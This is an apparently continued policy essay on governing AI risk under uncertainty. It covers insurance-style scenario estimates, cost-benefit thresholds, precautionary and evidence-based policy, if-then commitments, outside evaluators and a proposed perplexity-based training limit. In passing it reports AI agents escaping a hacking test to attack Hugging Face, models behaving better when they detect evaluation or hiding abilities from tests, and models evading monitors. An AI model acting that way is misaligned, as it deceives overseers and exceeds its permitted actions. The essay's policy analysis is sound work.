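Averaged over thousands of imaginary decades, these estimates come to the correct $3 billion. But a country lives through only one decade at a time, and no single decade gives the right estimate. The estimate is usually too low, which encourages complacency, and after a pandemic it is nearly 70 times too high. In this example, a government that follows the historical record will tend to do too little before a disaster and too much after it, even if nobody panics or acts out of cowardice.

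The steady rate is a simplification. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real disasters may come in clusters, for instance when attackers learn a new method and use it repeatedly. If the same number of disasters came in groups of three, there would be 0.007 groups a year. The chance of a quiet decade would then rise to 93 per cent, so a quiet decade would be even weaker evidence of safety.

It is harder to establish where 0.02 and 0.001 come from. In the Treasury's exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. The exercise is a much weaker precedent for estimating how often such attacks happen. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters in their model, but assume that these average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask what justifies that assumption.

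### Can underwriters restrain inflated fears?

A team whose job is to imagine catastrophes might well frighten people. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety". They define a "red line event" as one whose expected harm would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI, and ask what happens if someone greatly overestimates such an event.

In their first case, the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. Suppose the true figures are those in the example, and a regulator will delay AI once the estimated average loss reaches $10 billion a year. If the underwriters overestimate the rate of the pandemic tenfold, its estimated average loss rises from $2 billion to $20 billion a year. This brings the total to $21 billion, and the regulator imposes an unjustified delay. An analyst who had never heard the story would have avoided this mistake. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and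 add that such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one.

Later rounds can correct a mistake made by one group, but not one made by every group. If nine groups of underwriters put the pandemic's average loss at $2 billion and one mistakenly puts it at $20 billion, the mean is $3.8 billion, and the total stays well below the regulator's threshold.

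In the second case, the writers are anxious but the underwriters are calm. Because the underwriters did not write the story, they can assess it sceptically and give it a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues regard this separation as the main protection against exaggerated fear. The separation is sensible because people with a stake in a story should not be the ones who judge it.

But the model does not show that the arrangement works, because its assumptions guarantee that calm underwriters will improve the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues assume in this case that the catastrophe's true probability is close to zero, that a naive observer would overestimate it, and that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. If the danger is real, the same calm would lead underwriters to miss it. Underwriters who habitually cut the rate of the pandemic from 0.001 to 0.0001 would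 reduce the estimated total from $3 billion to $1.2 billion, and their judgment would seem sound until the pandemic happened.

Underwriters might also become alarmed. Even if they work separately from the writers, both groups would have read the same alarming stories after a summer like that of 2026. Publishing each round's estimates could make this worse, because later underwriters may copy earlier ones in an informational cascade. Underwriters could reduce this risk by submitting their estimates before seeing anyone else's.

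The detail in the stories may also mislead underwriters. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a specific story more likely than a general statement that includes it, although adding detail can never make a story more likely. The Atlanta bombing, at that exact corner and in that wind, has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters have to estimate the chance of anything broadly like it, and a vivid account of one version may raise their estimate.

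Insurers lose money if they badly misprice a real policy, but nobody loses money by misjudging a hypothetical pandemic, and decades may pass before anyone can check the estimate. Underwriters might keep their professional habits without the risk of losing money, but this is a guess about how people behave and can't be settled mathematically.

In the example, the true average loss is $3 billion, so the anxious underwriters' estimate of $21 billion is off by $18 billion, while an analyst's estimate of zero is off by only $3 billion. This contradicts the claim by Carpenter and colleagues that even biased speculation gives a better estimate of risk than none, as long as it produces new scenarios.

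Researchers could test the claim by giving randomly chosen underwriters either a dramatic or a plain version of the same scenario and seeing whether those who read the dramatic version give it a higher probability. They could also ask about events with known frequencies, such as large chemical fires, to check whether the underwriters' estimates are generally too high or too low. Accurate estimates for chemical fires wouldn't prove that the underwriters could judge an AI catastrophe, but inaccurate ones would be a strong reason not to rely on their judgment.

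Scenarios can also help readers look for ways to prevent a loss, whatever its probability. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point at which somebody could have intervened. In June 2026 a writer might have imagined AI agents that leave a hacking test, attack an outside company and go unnoticed by their developer for a week. OpenAI could have checked the same afternoon whether anyone was watching its agents, even if insurers went on arguing for months about how likely such an attack was.

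## Rules for acting before the evidence is complete

It takes hardly any evidence to justify checking whether someone is watching a company's AI agents, because the check costs almost nothing. Expensive precautions need a better case. The usual rule, a version of the one Mueller and Stewart applied to homeland security, is to act if

probability of the harm × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of acting.

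### A worked example

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $500 billion, and a safety rule would reduce the risk by 30 per cent. The rule would cost $2 billion, including the value of the research it delays. If the disaster were otherwise certain, the rule would save $150 billion on average. It is therefore worth adopting if the probability of disaster is above 2 ÷ 150, or about 1.3 per cent.

Suppose half the experts put the probability at 0.1 per cent, the other half put it at 10 per cent, and the government thinks each group is equally likely to be right. It can adopt the rule immediately or first run a test that reveals which group is right.

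| Policy | Net benefit if the probability is 0.1% | Net benefit if it is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Act now | −$1.85 billion | $13 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Test first, then act only if the probability is 10% | $0 | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |

The test is worth about $0.9 billion because half the time it prevents a rule that costs more than it saves. Without a test, the government should still adopt the rule if it thinks the pessimists have more than about a one-in-eight chance of being right, even though half the experts consider the rule a waste.

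If the danger is equally great in each of the next ten years, each year spent waiting for the test gives up a tenth of the protection. After about 15 months, the lost protection equals the benefit of the test.

An unreliable test may be worth nothing. Suppose it detects the danger in only 80 per cent of the cases where the pessimists are right, and never raises a false alarm. After a reassuring result, the chance that they are right is still one in six. That is above the one-in-eight threshold, so the government should adopt the rule whatever the result and gains nothing by testing. Evaluators face this problem when AI models behave better because they detect that they are being tested.

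### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation treats every loss as a sum of money that a country can eventually recover. No one could recover from human extinction, and it is hard even to put a number on that loss. Smaller irreversible steps also need special care. A government that delays the publication of a model's weights can still allow it next year, but it cannot undo publication afterward. The basic rule leaves out the value of being able to decide later, with better evidence.

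The rule also needs a probability, and for some dangers nobody has a good estimate. In those cases, a government could compare how much it would regret each possible mistake. In the example, acting needlessly wastes $1.85 billion, while failing to act when the pessimists are right forgoes $13 billion. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will therefore act. But this method ignores how likely each mistake is, so anyone can change the answer by imagining a bigger disaster.

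The case for forceful action can weaken even as the evidence of danger grows, because decisive evidence sometimes arrives too late to use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with an epidemic. Closing a border works best in the first days, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they know much more, the infection has spread and closing the border achieves much less.

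### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws rely on the precautionary principle, which comes in mild and strict versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Few people object to this mild version. The strict version prohibits a risky activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

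In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein objected that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a medical AI system might prevent some wrong diagnoses and cause others. The principle seems clear only because people notice one danger and overlook the other. Kuran and Sunstein describe a proposal to require small children to fly in their own safety seats. An analysis found that it would increase deaths, because some families would drive to avoid the extra fare, and this finding helped defeat the proposal.

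This objection works against the strict version, but it is weaker when the two risks are very unequal. If one option might kill thousands and the other might kill everyone, it is a mistake to forbid both equally. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which a government that cannot estimate the probabilities pays special attention to the worst outcomes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes a strongly precautionary view of AI and calls for an international halt to frontier development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of the present course. As a first step, they propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop development if governments decide to. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could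 still support building the off switch in case one is needed later.

Unlike a fire exit, an off switch would give governments new powers. They would have to monitor the specialised chips that developers use, and might misuse that control. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful political lock-in under their plan as medium and list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks. They think the plan is worth these drawbacks because they consider the danger so likely. A reader who puts the danger at one in a thousand could easily decide that the same drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

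### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some politicians and researchers want a high standard of proof before governments restrict AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

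Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such standards favour inaction because the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from the industry. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

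Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for proof to gain time. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Readers should know about such interests, but a demand for proof can still be sound when others make it, even though tobacco companies abused that argument.

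Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation at once, because process regulation produces information.

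They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, they counted nine fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States. One of their proposals would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. Lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the document in court. If a judge could also hold missing records against a company, companies would have less reason to follow that advice.

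Both positions have trouble with the historical cases. A high standard of proof would have spared apple growers the Alar panic. But under that standard, governments would also have ignored the warning about CFCs until someone had observed the damage, and the preparations of the early 1980s would not have been ready when the ozone hole appeared. On the other side, Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. But the American rules on dangerous pathogens were largely process regulation, and they probably contributed to the fall in anthrax papers per million dollars. So process regulation can be a heavy burden, at least when it goes well beyond paperwork.

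The basic rule removes part of the disagreement, because the evidence needed to justify a measure depends on its cost. The table again uses a loss of $500 billion, and its costs and effects are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | $20 million | 1% | 0.4% |
| The safety rule in the example | $2 billion | 30% | 1.3% |
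| A long halt to frontier training | $100 billion | 80% | 25% |

Bommasani and his colleagues asked for strong evidence only before policies that involve a large commitment, a requirement that fits the last row of the table much better than the first. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since recommended many measures that would produce evidence, such as testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They have not agreed on how to handle an expensive measure against a danger that may become provable only when it is too late.

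### Shielding officials from a panic

Kuran and Sunstein proposed several reforms to stop availability cascades from producing bad law. A new congressional committee would rank many kinds of risk and have a say over both legislation and spending. A stronger White House office would set priorities among the regulatory agencies and check that each rule's benefits justified its costs. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind each proposal. Courts could strike down a regulation if the agency had no plausible evidence that it would do more good than harm.

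These reforms guard against false alarms by slowing the response and making officials compare a frightening risk with others. They could also reduce missed dangers, because officials would have authority to act on serious risks that the public ignores. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the United States could have saved another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost by spending its safety budget differently.

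Officials shielded from public opinion can also be wrong. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that where events are hard to predict, experts may be more overconfident than people who know how little they know. The experts who understand AI best may also have worked for a developer or hope to do so, which means the industry can still influence them even when public opinion doesn't.

They also wanted a public website listing the probability of each risk, with simple summaries for most readers and technical detail for those who wanted it. Where scientists disagreed, the site would explain the dispute. For a danger like Alar, such a site might have calmed many parents within days. An entry on human extinction from AI would not reassure readers, because the estimates would have to range from about 0.1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. The site would be more useful for narrower questions, such as how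 much a new data centre adds to local electricity bills.

The site's surveys might suit AI better. The site would publish surveys that guaranteed anonymity alongside surveys that did not, so readers could see what people believed but would not say openly. A regular survey like this among employees of AI companies could reveal fear of AI, or doubts about that fear, that they keep to themselves.

Kuran and Sunstein's most contentious suggestion was to cautiously support laws that let producers sue over false statements about their products. Twelve American states had such laws for perishable foods. Kuran and Sunstein favoured them only if they were limited to deliberate falsehoods, and admitted that they might deter people from reporting real hazards. That drawback seems decisive for AI, because much of the public's information about dangerous models comes from employees and researchers who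 could not afford a lawsuit, even one they would win.

### Promises made in advance

People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or event appears. Governments already plan for disasters in a similar way, for example by starting an evacuation when a river reaches a set height.

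The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected show why the sceptics and the concerned group might both agree to a conditional precaution. Suppose they promise to spend $2 billion on it if evaluators find that AI can survive on its own outside the laboratory. The sceptics gave this a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030, so they would expect the promise to cost $20 million on average. The concerned group gave it a 25 per cent chance, which makes their expected cost $500 million. The sceptics can accept the promise because they think they will probably never have to pay, and the concerned group can accept it because the precaution will be ready if they are right.

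Such a promise limits false alarms because nobody takes the main precaution until the sign appears, and it limits missed dangers because people have already argued about what to do. It also addresses Gwern's complaint about warning shots, because people must say beforehand what would count as one.

The promise fails if the sign comes too late or not at all. Both groups in that study implied that a catastrophe would probably not follow an earlier disaster on the scale they considered, so a commitment that waits for mass casualties would miss most of the danger. A dangerous ability is a better trigger than actual harm, if evaluators can detect it. The promise must also be enforceable. A company that has promised only itself to pause can change its policy when a competitor catches up, but it would face a penalty for doing so if the pause were required by law or backed by a deposit.

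### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date limits the damage from a false alarm. Suppose the rule in the worked example costs $2 billion a year, and researchers establish during the first year that the optimists were right. Letting the rule expire at the end of that year would limit the total cost to $2 billion, whereas keeping it for 18 years, as happened with some powers in the PATRIOT Act, would raise it to $36 billion.

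Those powers had expiry dates too, and Congress kept renewing them. An expiry date forces a vote but doesn't provide evidence about whether the rule worked, so it would help to require an independent study of what the rule had prevented and what research it had delayed, due several months before the vote. Expiry can also leave a danger unchecked if a useful rule lapses during an unrelated dispute, as the surveillance power known as Section 702 did in June 2026. A short automatic extension would reduce that risk, though legislators could come to rely on it.

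Scheduled reviews are less drastic because the rule continues unless someone changes it. Kolt and colleagues compared how four sets of AI rules allow for revision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary guidance on AI risk a "living document" and reviews it regularly. The EU's AI Act is difficult to amend, but officials can update some of its provisions and the standards that go with it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was much easier to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

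None of the four specified what information would prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But a review without any agreed test can easily become a formality. Legislators could name a few findings that would require them to reconsider, such as a well-run trial in which beginners succeeded at dangerous laboratory work, and leave the rest to judgement.

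### Investigators and evaluators

After an incident, an independent investigation can correct both exaggeration and complacency. METR and Redwood Research, for example, corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This changed which remedy made sense, because the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and hiding the test's solutions more carefully would have done little about that. Without published findings on the Minab strike, the public cannot judge what remedy it calls for.

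Investigators can do this work only after something has gone wrong. Evaluators placed inside a company might notice a danger earlier, and could also report that a rumoured one was unfounded. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A notice on the website hosting Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot project towards similar evaluations at OpenAI.

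Giving evaluators access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable because publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check that evidence themselves.

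One remedy listed by Casper and colleagues is to give regulators the full documents and the public an edited version. This works only if the regulator employs people who can understand the documents. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding if a company can end its arrangement with them whenever it likes. A legal right of entry, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would make them less dependent on the company's goodwill.

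### Scientific panels

Legislators who must judge a frightening claim quickly need a summary of the existing evidence. The International AI Safety Report is the most developed attempt to provide one for AI. Its latest full edition, from early 2026, sets out where experts agree and disagree, which makes it harder for an alarmed politician to present a speculative danger as settled or for a company to present it as refuted.

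The report's main weakness is that it goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition appeared months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Its editors had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

The United Nations has a separate, independent scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly agreed to create it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They are to summarise the research every year without prescribing policy. This restriction makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel, but it also stops the panel from telling them when the evidence is strong enough to act.

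If the two bodies reach the same conclusion, governments should not count it as two separate confirmations, because both rely on much the same research. To keep experts from copying one another, a panel could collect their estimates before they meet and publish the full range as well as the agreed text.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed what amounts to an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its score, the log-perplexity or "loss", is

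log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens in a test passage and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. The following scores come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

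| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to pass agreed limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes one milestone he had in mind, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

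OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later. They argued that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

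One advantage of using perplexity as a trigger is that the limit applies however developers reach the score, whereas a limit on computing power weakens as they learn to do more with the same chips. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That could give some warning before a dangerous model is finished.

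Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless sees three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's scale of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
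|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure may work better now, but developers could shift their effort away from pretraining again.

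Kaplan's second objection is that developers could avoid the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could thus make AI more dangerous. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance faster when the limit rose.

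Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One company's software divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,500, so their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Only the second model would violate a rule that scores stay above 0.70. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object, although the distortion is real. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove the distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen.

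凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people fear but harder to measure in advance, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

Developers who use several measures have to decide how many must reach their limits before work stops. Suppose each of three measures flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

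| Stop if | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure reaches its limit | 99% | 27% |
| At least two do | 90% | 3% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.1% |

One warning signal is enough to justify a short, inexpensive pause for further tests, because a false alarm would do little harm. A halt of several years might require two signals. However, the tests' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that can hide its abilities from one test may also hide them from another, in which case three reassuring results are only slightly better evidence of safety than one.

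Someone outside the companies would also have to take the measurements. To check perplexity, an inspector would need to run the raw model, before reinforcement learning and long before release, on a text the developer had not chosen.
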